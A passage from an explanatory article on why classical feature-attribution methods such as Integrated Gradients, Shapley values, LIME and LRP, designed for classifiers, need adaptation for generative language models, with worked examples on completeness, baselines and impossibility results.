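# Why feature-attribution methods built for classifiers do not carry over directly to generative models

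## What does a feature-attribution method take in, and what does it return?

A feature-attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model. It divides the model's input into features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a review or the entries on a patient's chart, and gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. People usually view these numbers as a heatmap, with the influential pixels or words in a strong colour. Researchers developed the best-known methods between 2013 and 2017 with classifiers in mind, which assign an input such as an image or a document to one of a fixed list of classes. Generative models, which write text or produce images over many steps, came into wide use later, and the older methods need changes to work with them.

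*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) shows how these scores can reveal a flaw that test accuracy misses. It describes a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Scoring the words of one post showed that "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion, contributed much to the decision. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned an accident of the dataset.

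### The classifier and its scores

Let f be a classifier and x = (x₁, …, xₙ) an input with n features. For each class c the classifier computes a raw score S(c), the logit of that class, which can be any real number. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to 1:

p(c | x) = exp S(c) / Σₖ exp S(k)

Suppose a classifier of animal photographs computes the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The log-probability of a class is the natural logarithm of its probability, so the log-probability of cat is about −0.41. A log-probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls.

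Each class has its own logit, but its probability depends on the logits of all the classes. If the dog logit drops from 1 to −1, the probability of cat rises to 0.84 even though the cat logit has not changed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximised the logit when they searched for the image that a network would score highest for a class, because a search that maximises the probability can succeed by lowering the other classes' logits.

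Explaining a prediction requires first choosing a scalar target, which is the classifier's output for one class on a chosen scale. An attribution method takes the classifier f, the input x, the choice of target and a baseline x′, and returns n attribution scores φ₁, …, φₙ, one for each feature. Explaining several classes takes one run per class, and each run returns a separate set of scores. From here on, f(x) means the value of the scalar target at x.

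The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of the features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies using one by pointing to how people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. The paper suggests a black image for image models and, for text models, a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent the word.

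### How the methods compute the scores

The simplest score is the gradient,

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the target changes when feature i changes a tiny bit and the others stay put. Simonyan and colleagues computed it for every pixel of a photograph in a single backward pass through the network and plotted its absolute value.

Multiplying the gradient by the feature's own value gives gradient times input:

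φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investment example to explain how gradients differ from gradient times input. Someone puts 100,000 dollars into one investment and 1,000 into another, and a linear model predicts the capital after ten years as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, the amounts that each investment contributes to the predicted 115,000 dollars, and so ranks the first investment higher. Both scores can miss a feature's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both scores are 0 even though the feature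 alone produced the output.

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, needs no calculus. One puts the baseline value in the place of a single feature, runs the model again and records the drop:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

This requires an extra run of the model for each feature, which is slow for images. Covering a patch of pixels at a time takes fewer runs, but Ancona and colleagues show that the heatmap then changes with the size of the patch.

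Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects gradients all along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For a photograph with a black baseline, the picture fades in as α goes from 0 to 1. The method averages each pixel's gradient over the fade and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel's value. In the example of the function with the flat stretch, the gradient is 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average gradient is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so its score is 1, which matches the change in the function's output. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations were enough.

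Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate them with a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties together have a majority and no party has one alone, so the Shapley value of each is ⅓, the small party's included. For a model, the features are the players. Let v(S) be the value of the target when only the features in the set S are present, and let |S| be the number of features in S. Then

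φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The weight in the first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. So a Shapley value is the average gain that a feature brings on arrival, over all orders in which the features could arrive.

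Most models cannot run on an input with missing features, so v(S) needs a definition. In SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. The usual approximation replaces the missing features with values from other examples in the data. A simpler choice takes all the replacement values from one baseline. Either way, the exact formula needs a value for each of the 2ⁿ sets of features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, puts the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, people estimate the average from a sample.

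LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Each feature becomes a switch zᵢ, 1 for present and 0 for absent. For text a switch is usually a word, and for an image it is a patch of similar pixels. LIME turns switches off at random, runs the classifier on each mutilated input z, and looks for the linear function g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ that makes

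Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

as small as possible. The weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the original input, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the number of non-zero scores small enough for a person to read. The scores are the fitted coefficients φᵢ.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works from the inside of a neural network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output, whose relevance they set equal to f(x), and hand the relevance back one layer at a time. If neuron i sends the signal aᵢ through a connection of weight wᵢₖ to neuron k, then the part of neuron k's relevance Rₖ that goes back to i is

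Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ.

A neuron with relevance 6 that received contributions of 4 and −1 from two other neurons passes 8 back to the first and −2 to the second. Each neuron adds up the relevance it receives, and the sum at each input feature is that feature's score. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes the same procedure for text, with one relevance score per input variable for each class, so a word can count for one class and against another.

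### Completeness

Several of these methods satisfy an equation that ties the scores to the target:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

An attribution method satisfies completeness, which writers on Shapley values call efficiency, if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. Each score is then in the same unit as the output. If the output is a logit that rises from 0 at the baseline to 3 at the input, a score of 2 means that the feature accounts for 2 of those 3 points, and a negative score means that it pulled the logit down. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". Without it, the scores still rank the features, but they can't be read as shares of the change in output.

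Integrated Gradients is complete because integrating a function's gradient along a path gives the function's total change, provided the function is smooth enough. Shapley values are complete because, whatever order the features are added in, the gains sum to the change in output from no features to all of them, and averaging over orders doesn't change that sum. LRP conserves f(x), so its scores sum to f(x) itself rather than to its difference from a baseline value. The gradient, gradient times input and occlusion are not guaranteed to be complete. Neither is LIME, since Ribeiro and colleagues chose its weights π(z) by judgement. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the fit produce Shapley values, and used them in Kernel SHAP.

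### One function, two answers

A function with two features is enough to make the methods disagree. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂

at the input (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0). The function is 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so complete scores have to add up to 3.

The gradients are 1 + 2x₂ and 2x₁, which equal 3 and 2 at (1, 1). Gradient times input gives the same values because both features equal 1. For occlusion, f(0, 1) = 0 and f(1, 0) = 1, so removing the first feature lowers the output by 3 and removing the second lowers it by 2. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along the points (α, α), where they are 1 + 2α and 2α, and gets 2 and 1. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. If x₁ is added first, it contributes 1 and x₂ then contributes 2. If x₂ is added first, it contributes 0 and x₁ then contributes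 3. The averages are again 2 and 1.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Occlusion (leave-one-out) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Every method credits the term x₁ to the first feature. The methods differ on the interaction 2·x₁·x₂, which equals 2 when both features are present and 0 when either is missing. Because removing either feature eliminates the whole interaction, occlusion credits the full 2 to each feature, and the sum of its attributions is 2 too high. Gradient times input gives the same result here because the function is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed, so slope times distance equals the drop in output. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values count the interaction once and split it evenly between the two features.

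Occlusion's score of 2 for x₂ is the right answer for someone who wants to know what happens if x₂ goes missing, and a score of 1 would mislead them. But no pair of scores can match the effect of every removal in this example. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 3, removing x₂ lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by only 3, while the two separate scores add up to 5. The mismatch arises because the features interact, and one score per feature cannot also represent that interaction. Ancona and colleagues prove that, unless the model behaves linearly on the task, none of the methods they compare produces scores that add up to the effect of removing every possible set of features.

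The even split in the table also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give (0, 2), because x₁ no longer differs from its reference value and x₂ accounts for the whole increase in output from 1 to 3. The two methods can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, the feature that sets the minimum, while the Shapley values are ½ each. They call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

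LIME's scores fall between the two rows of the table, at a point that depends on π. If π halves a point's weight for each feature switched off, and there is no penalty Ω, a fit to all four on-off combinations gives scores of about 2.33 and 1.33. A narrower neighbourhood moves them towards (3, 2). The table has no row for LRP because the formula for f does not determine LRP's scores. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways can get different scores, which Sundararajan and colleagues count as a defect.

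Such disagreements are common outside toy examples. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of features and 0 would mean no relation. So there were already open questions about the classical methods before anyone applied them to generated text.

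### From one prediction to a text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive language model, the usual kind, writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these into the probabilities of the next token. The model then appends one token to the text and repeats the step with the longer text as its input. (Diffusion models, which refine a whole image or text over many passes, generate differently.)

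Write x for the prompt and y = (y₁, …, yₘ) for the output. The tokens already written when the model predicts the next one are the generated prefix. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". If each French word is one token and the four steps have probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the probability of the sentence is their product, 0.324. People mostly work with the log-probability instead, which is the sum of the four separate log-probabilities (about −1.13), because sums are easier to handle than long products of small numbers.

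The scale of the target matters even at a single step. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a language model's answers to 120 short questions and compared three targets for the same output token: its logit, its log-probability and its probability. The pairwise rank correlations between the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. The lowest was between log-probability and probability, even though a higher log-probability always means a higher probability.

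Which token the model writes next depends on the decoding method as well as the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt produces the same text every time. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so if "noir" has a probability of 0.9, about one run in ten continues with something else. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text as a whole. If the most probable first token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, the pair has a probability of 0.30. Another first token with a probability of 0.4 and a continuation with 0.9 would give 0.36, but greedy decoding misses this pair because it rejects the first token.

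All the methods above compare the model's output on the original input with its output on an altered one, or use gradients for much the same purpose. When the output is text, there are two ways to make this comparison. If "black" in the prompt is changed to "white", re-scoring keeps the tokens of "Le chien est noir" and computes how probable they would be after the new prompt. If "noir" now has a probability of 0.02 and the other three words keep theirs, the probability of the sentence falls from 0.324 to 0.0072. In regeneration, the model writes a new output, probably "Le chien est blanc". According to Nguyen, re-scoring measures how strongly the prompt supports a particular text, whereas regeneration shows what the model would have written instead.

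The classical formulas explain one number and assume that the whole input is available before the model runs. A generative model returns text or an image, and it adds its own output, often randomly sampled tokens, to its input as it runs.

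## Why do the classical methods need a single number and a fixed input?

Attribution formulas subtract, average and differentiate a model's outputs, so the outputs must be numbers. The formulas also compare outputs at different inputs, so some things must stay the same between runs. Classifiers meet both conditions so easily that descriptions of the methods seldom mention them.

### Where the number enters the formulas

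Occlusion subtracts the output on an altered input from the output on the original. If the outputs are the sentences "Le chien est noir" and "Le chien est blanc", they can't be subtracted until someone picks a rule, called a scalarizer, that turns a sentence into a number. LIME has the same problem, since it squares the difference between the model's output and the output of a linear function.

A vector, meaning a list of numbers, causes less trouble than a sentence, because subtraction works on it entry by entry. Suppose a model returns m numbers, f₁(x) to fₘ(x), from n features. The derivatives then fill a table with m rows and n columns, the Jacobian matrix, whose entry in row j and column i is ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ. The gradient scores for one output are one row of this table. Give the two-feature example a second output:

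f₁(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂

f₂(x₁, x₂) = −2·x₁ + 3·x₂

At the input (1, 1), the outputs are 3 and 1, and the rows of the Jacobian are (3, 2) for f₁ and (−2, 3) for f₂. x₁ ranks above x₂ in the first row but below it in the second, and the matrix does not determine which row to use.

The same question arises for completeness, which requires the scores to sum to f(x) − f(x′), a difference of two numbers. With two outputs and the baseline (0, 0), this difference is the pair (3, 1), so each feature's score must also be a pair. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give (2, −2) to x₁ and (1, 3) to x₂. These pairs add up to (3, 1), so completeness still holds, but they don't rank the features. The feature x₁ raises the first output by 2 and lowers the second by 2, and we can't say whether it matters more than x₂ without first deciding how much each output counts relative to the other.

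Shapley values require a single number because they come from game theory, where the payoff of each group of players is a real number. For a prediction with several components, Beechey and colleagues recommend computing a separate set of Shapley values for each component. LIME likewise needs a separate regression for each component. LRP has to start from relevance assigned at the output layer, usually all of it to the output of a single class.

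### Why a classifier supplies the number at no cost

A classifier has a fixed, finite list of classes and computes a logit for each one on every input. It has a cat logit for a photograph, for the same photograph with a patch covered, and for an all-black image, even if it would classify the black image as something else. The formulas need this because they compare the same quantity across inputs.

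The logit is more useful than the name of the winning class because it shows changes that don't alter the winner. A feature could lower the cat logit from 8 to 3 while the winning class stays "cat", and the name would switch to "dog" only once the dog logit was higher.

Choosing the class is usually easy too. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to photographs, they explained the class with the highest score. If someone has labelled the image, the true class is another natural candidate. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a large family of attribution methods by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to analyse, and how to condense the results into scores. The behaviour can be the probability of the true class or the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. All of these targets are numbers that come directly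 from the classifier's output.

### What to do with several outputs

Any weighted sum of outputs, w₁f₁ + … + wₘfₘ, is a single number, so every classical method applies to it. Choosing one class means giving that class a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are also linear, which means the scores for a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of each function's scores. In the example, the scores are (2, 1) for f₁ and (−2, 3) for f₂, and these determine the scores for any other choice of weights.

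| Weights on f₁ and f₂ | Value at (1, 1) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 and −1 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 and 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

With equal weights, x₁ seems to contribute nothing because its effects on the two outputs cancel. With weights of 1 and −1, it contributes twice the total. All five rows are correct explanations of different numbers computed from the same model at the same input.

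Sometimes the meaning of the outputs determines the weights. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a prostate cancer model that outputs two probabilities of death, one with treatment and one without. The difference between them is the effect of the treatment, so a doctor who wants to know why treatment would help this patient can use the weights 1 and −1.

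Other outputs have no such meaning. An autoencoder, for instance, is a network that compresses an image into a short vector and then tries to rebuild the image from it. People often keep the vector as a summary of the image, but nobody has assigned a meaning to its seventh entry. For these cases Crabbé and van der Schaar propose using the output itself as the weights. They define a new function

g(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩ = f₁(x)·f₁(x̃) + … + fₘ(x)·fₘ(x̃),

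where x is the input to be explained and x̃ is any altered version of it. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Since x stays put, the weights f₁(x) to fₘ(x) are constants, and g is an ordinary function with one output. Any linear attribution method can then score the features for g. The output in the example is (3, 1), so g is 3·f₁ + f₂ and the scores are the (4, 6) in the last row of the table.

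The idea comes from classifiers, where one could compute attribution scores for every class, not just the winning one, and weight them by the class probabilities. If one class has a probability close to 1, the result is almost the usual explanation. If several classes have substantial probabilities, each of them contributes. Computing the classes separately would take m·n scores, but linearity allows a single run on the weighted sum. The entries of an autoencoder's vector aren't probabilities, but they are often neuron activations, so an inactive neuron has a weight of 0 and drops out of the explanation.

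Completeness carries over in a changed form. If the original method is complete, the scores for g add up to g(x) minus its value at the baseline. And g(x) is the inner product of f(x) with itself, which is the squared length of the output vector:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = ‖f(x)‖² − b₀

In the example, the squared length is 3² + 1² = 10, the baseline term b₀ is 0, and the scores add up to 4 + 6 = 10. So the scores are shares of a squared length, which is a less intuitive unit than points of a logit.

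Crabbé and van der Schaar also prove that rotating the output vector leaves the label-free scores unchanged, which is useful when the directions of the axes are arbitrary. For example, a quarter turn replaces the outputs (f₁, f₂) with (f₂, −f₁). This changes the equal-weight scores from (0, 4) to (−4, 2), but the label-free scores stay at (4, 6). The label-free scores do still depend on the scale of each axis. If f₂ were measured in units a tenth of the size, its values would be ten times as large and the label-free scores would be (−194, 303).

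An alternative to choosing weights is to draw a separate heatmap for each output. Crabbé and van der Schaar examined such heatmaps for autoencoders trained to make each entry of the vector represent a separate property of the image. They expected the heatmaps to differ more as this part of the training was strengthened, but on images of simple shapes the heatmaps became more alike. A likely reason is that a shape's position and size are both visible at its edges, so entries that represent different properties can depend on the same pixels.

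### What "fixed input" means

Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME all change the input and run the model again, and Integrated Gradients evaluates the model on inputs between the baseline and x. They can do this because the model is a function defined on many inputs. So "fixed input" cannot mean an input that never changes. The classical formulas need four other things.

The classical methods need a fixed list of features. They give each of the n features a score, φ₁ to φₙ, so the features must be the same in every run. The Shapley formula uses n in its weights and sums over subsets of the list. LIME defines one on/off variable per feature before it runs the classifier. Inputs can differ in length, since one film review may have 80 words and another 300, but the full list of features is known once the method is given a review to explain.

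The formulas also treat the features as things that the model did not produce. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the effect of changing xᵢ while every other feature stays fixed, and occlusion holds the others fixed in the same way. This is harmless if all the features come from outside the model. But suppose the model computed x₂ by copying x₁ before it evaluated f₁ = x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂. The partial derivative with respect to x₁ at (1, 1) is still 3, which is correct for the influence of x₁ with x₂ held fixed. It is wrong for the whole influence of x₁, because raising x₁ also raises x₂, and f₁ then grows at a rate of 5.

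The model must also give one definite value for each input. Occlusion credits a feature with the drop in output between a run with it and a run without it, which is valid only if repeated runs on an unchanged input give the same value. If the output varied by 0.5 between such runs, a drop of 0.3 could be due to chance. Completeness has the same requirement, because f(x) and f(x′) must be particular numbers. A classifier in normal use meets it because its logits are computed from the input by fixed arithmetic. In LIME and the sampled version of Shapley values, the randomness comes from the choice of altered inputs, and taking more samples reduces its effect. When a model samples text at random, however, the quantity to be explained itself varies.

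Finally, occlusion, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Shapley values must define what it means for an input feature to be "absent". The plain gradient doesn't need this definition because it measures only the effect of tiny changes to the input.

| Method | List of features | What happens to the other features | Which values have to be definite | Stand-in for an absent feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
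| Gradient | one derivative each | they keep their values | the slope at x | none |
| Gradient times input | one derivative each | they keep their values | the slope at x | zero, implicitly |
| Occlusion | one extra run each | they keep their values | f(x) and the output of each extra run | x′ᵢ |
| Integrated Gradients | one integral each | they move along the line, but each derivative holds them still | the slope at every point of the line | x′ᵢ |
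| Shapley values | all 2ⁿ subsets | those in S keep their values | v(S) for every subset | the rule that defines v(S) |
| LIME | one switch each | their switches vary independently | f(z) for every altered input | the switch at 0 |
| LRP | one neuron each at the input layer | relevance stops at the input layer | the signals of one run | none |

Violations are hardest to notice in the column on the other features. A missing number or an uncertain value usually stops a calculation or makes its results unstable. But if the model has produced some of the features, the calculation still runs and the scores look normal.

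An image or a patient's chart already meets the conditions about the feature list, where the features come from, and definite values. The whole image exists before the classifier runs, the classifier had no part in making it, and the same image produces the same logits each time. Defining an "absent" feature has been a problem for the classical methods from the start, so it did not arise with generative models.

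### Absence was already a problem for classifiers

When Integrated Gradients uses a black image as the baseline to represent no image, every black pixel gets a score of exactly 0, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In a photograph of a black cat, the blackest parts of the cat therefore score 0, however much they matter to the classifier. A white baseline would have the same effect on the whitest parts of a polar bear.

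Sundararajan and colleagues say a baseline should meet two conditions. The model's score for the class should be near zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the whole output, and the baseline should contain no signal. The second condition is needed because someone could deliberately make a very slight change to a photograph of a microscope that gives it an elephant score of zero. If that image were the baseline, the explanation of an elephant photograph could include traces of the altered microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the second condition, but the researchers prefer black, partly because it can give cleaner pictures of edges.

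Shapley values need even more, namely an output for each subset of the features. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, point out that there is no agreed way to define this output. Write x_S for the known features and X_R for the rest, with a capital letter because the rest can vary. The main candidates are

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R), with the missing values from a baseline,

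v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], with the missing values from the data at large, and

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S], with the missing values from examples that match x on the known features.

The E is an average over the possible values of the missing features. Averaging over the whole dataset amounts to intervening on the features, because it fills in the missing values regardless of the known ones. Averaging only over examples that match the known features conditions on those features.

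The difference matters when features are correlated. For example, a loan model might use whether the applicant owns a home (x₁) and ignore whether the applicant pays property tax (x₂), so that f = x₁. Half the people in the data own a home, and the same half pay property tax. For an applicant who does both, the average output is ½ and the actual output is 1, so the two attributions must sum to ½. If the values for missing features come from the whole dataset, knowing x₂ doesn't change the expected output, and the Shapley values are ½ for home ownership and 0 for property tax. If they come only from examples that match the known features, knowing that the applicant pays property tax also tells us that the applicant owns a home, and each feature gets ¼.

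Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither choice is right in general. They describe the scores from intervening as "true to the model" and those from conditioning as "true to the data". In the loan example, an applicant who hopes to change the decision should use the score of 0, because paying property tax would do nothing. Someone studying which facts about people carry information about home ownership will prefer the equal scores, because either fact reveals the other.

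Not everyone accepts that a model's use of a feature is enough to justify a score. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that many popular methods give non-zero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose a model predicts a patient's own weight as x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is the patient's weight in clothes and x₂ is the weight of the clothes. The weight of people's clothes may be unrelated to their own weight, yet the model needs x₂ to correct x₁. For a reading of 75 kg with 4 kg of clothes, and a baseline of 72 kg with 2 kg of clothes, Integrated Gradients gives 3 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. The −2 describes the model correctly, and a score of 0 would hide a feature the prediction depends on. But it would be wrong to conclude from the −2 that light people wear heavy clothes. The objection therefore applies to using the scores to learn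 about the world rather than about the model.

Yeh and colleagues also describe practical drawbacks of each way of filling in missing values. Baselines and values from the data at large produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. If an image classifier labels pictures with many random black pixels "dog", that quirk will affect the Shapley values of any photograph of a dog. Yeh and colleagues also cite Slack and colleagues, who changed a model's behaviour only on such unnatural inputs and could then make its explanations look unbiased while the model stayed biased on real data.

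Matching examples avoid the unnatural inputs but are hard to find. Estimating the average by sampling can take 10 to 100 runs of the model for every subset. Averaging over the examples in the dataset that share the known values exactly takes less computation. But if every feature is measured to several decimal places, a single known value may match only x. Then v(S) equals f(x) for every subset except the empty one, and the first feature added gets all the credit. Since each feature is added first equally often, they all end up with the same Shapley value, even those that don't affect the model's output. Yeh and colleagues propose a definition of v(S) that takes both the model and the density of the data into account, and prove that it is the only one that satisfies their axioms, though the axioms themselves still have to be chosen.

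Integrated Gradients has a further problem with text, because the point halfway between the zero vector and the embedding of "black" is generally not the embedding of any word, whereas a half-faded photograph is still a photograph. On text, the method therefore averages gradients at inputs that the model never received in training. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the zero vector is not a valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zero is the natural limit of unimportance. This justifies the baseline but doesn't give a meaning to the points between it and the input. Two later methods, Discretized Integrated Gradients and Sequential Integrated Gradients, follow other paths, and Nguyen notes that they produce different scores. Completeness holds for any path from the baseline to the input, so it can't be used to choose between them.

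### When complete scores are no better than a guess

Even with a settled baseline and a single number to explain, people may not learn what they want to know from the scores. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that any complete and linear attribution method, such as Integrated Gradients or SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing when someone uses its scores to infer how a model behaves.

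A model with one feature shows how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two functions:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x up to x = ½, and 2 − x from there on

Both f and g are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. With only one feature, completeness forces the score to be 1 for both. But near the input f is rising and g is falling. If x is an applicant's income and the output is the chance of a loan, a slightly higher income raises that chance under f and lowers it under g. The score can't distinguish the two, so any rule for reading it, even a random one, must treat them alike. If the rule says "rising" with probability p, it is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy across the two is always 1/2.

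The construction extends to more features. If a model is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline give each feature the score its term would get alone, so we can bend any single term in the same way. Bending a term can also hide its feature. If the term rises between the baseline and the input and then returns to its starting value, the feature gets a score of 0 even though the model responds to it. This is a problem for people who use attribution to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a hospital's logo on an X-ray.

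Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem requires a class of possible models rich enough to contain functions that behave alike near the input but differently further away, or the reverse. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere, so the sign of a score and the direction of the change from the baseline together reveal whether the output rises or falls. The theorem also requires that the person drawing the conclusion has only the scores to go on.

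This worst-case result establishes that misleading pairs such as f and g exist within the class, but it doesn't establish how often trained networks contain such bends between a typical input and its baseline. It also doesn't apply to methods that lack completeness. The plain gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, which correctly describes the effect of a slightly higher income, although the gradient can be 0 for a feature that produced the entire output. The score of 1 from a complete method is also correct, but it measures how much the output changed between the baseline and the input.

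Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then testing the model on it directly. In the example, this takes one more run, at x = 1.1, where f returns 1.1 and g returns 0.9. For a question about a few particular changes, running the model on those changes takes less computation than attribution and is more reliable. Direct testing is less attractive when there are thousands of features and no particular change in mind, which is when people usually turn to attribution.

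The function g consists of two straight lines, so a single bend in the wrong place is enough to make an attribution misleading. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) therefore understates the theorem when it describes the result as showing that a linear explanation can't capture a "highly non-linear" model. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. Group scores would help with interactions like the term 2·x₁·x₂, whose value belongs to two features jointly, but not with f and g, which have one feature each.

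The theorem applies to language models too, because the log-probability of a given next token, like a cat logit, is a number that a neural network computes from its input. A method that is complete and linear therefore has the same weakness there. Nguyen notes that in some generative models Integrated Gradients is not complete in practice, so the theorem does not apply to it, but this doesn't make its scores more informative about the model's behaviour. Nguyen also observes that the theorem assumes a clearly specified task. Naming a class, a feature and a change to that feature is enough to specify the task for a classifier, but for a generated text one must also decide which part to explain and whether the words before it may change.

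## Is generating a text just a series of classifications?

At each step, an autoregressive language model performs a classification whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. There are tens of thousands of tokens, but no classical attribution formula depends on the number of classes. Walker and Ewetz (2025) conclude in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that any attribution method from the classification literature can explain the choice of a single token.

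A single step also has the fixed input that the formulas need. When the model is about to generate "noir", the prompt and the prefix "Le chien est" are already there, so the list of features is complete and contains nothing that the step itself produced. Even if decoding is random, the same tokens always give "noir" the same log-probability, because sampling happens after the logits are computed.

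The argument also extends to the whole text. The text's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so linear methods such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give each input a score for the text that is the sum of its scores for the steps. The same is true of occlusion. In the translation example, changing "black" to "white" lowered only the probability of "noir", from 0.9 to 0.02. With "white" as the baseline, "black" scores 0, 0, 0 and 3.81 at the four steps, which add up to its score of 3.81 for the sentence.

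This picture is complete for some uses of language models, such as those where the output is one word chosen from two. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked a model whether a film review was positive or negative and put four solved examples in the prompt. They treated each example as a feature and computed Shapley values for the answer "Positive". All four values were negative, so every example had made the model less confident in the right answer, including the one that showed a glowing review with the label "Positive".

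### What Inseq and Captum return

Two widely used software libraries apply the classical methods to longer outputs one step at a time. One of them, Inseq (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), first generates the model's text, then computes an explanation for each token in turn. This produces a table with a row for every input token and a column for every output token. Generated tokens also get rows once they become input to later steps.

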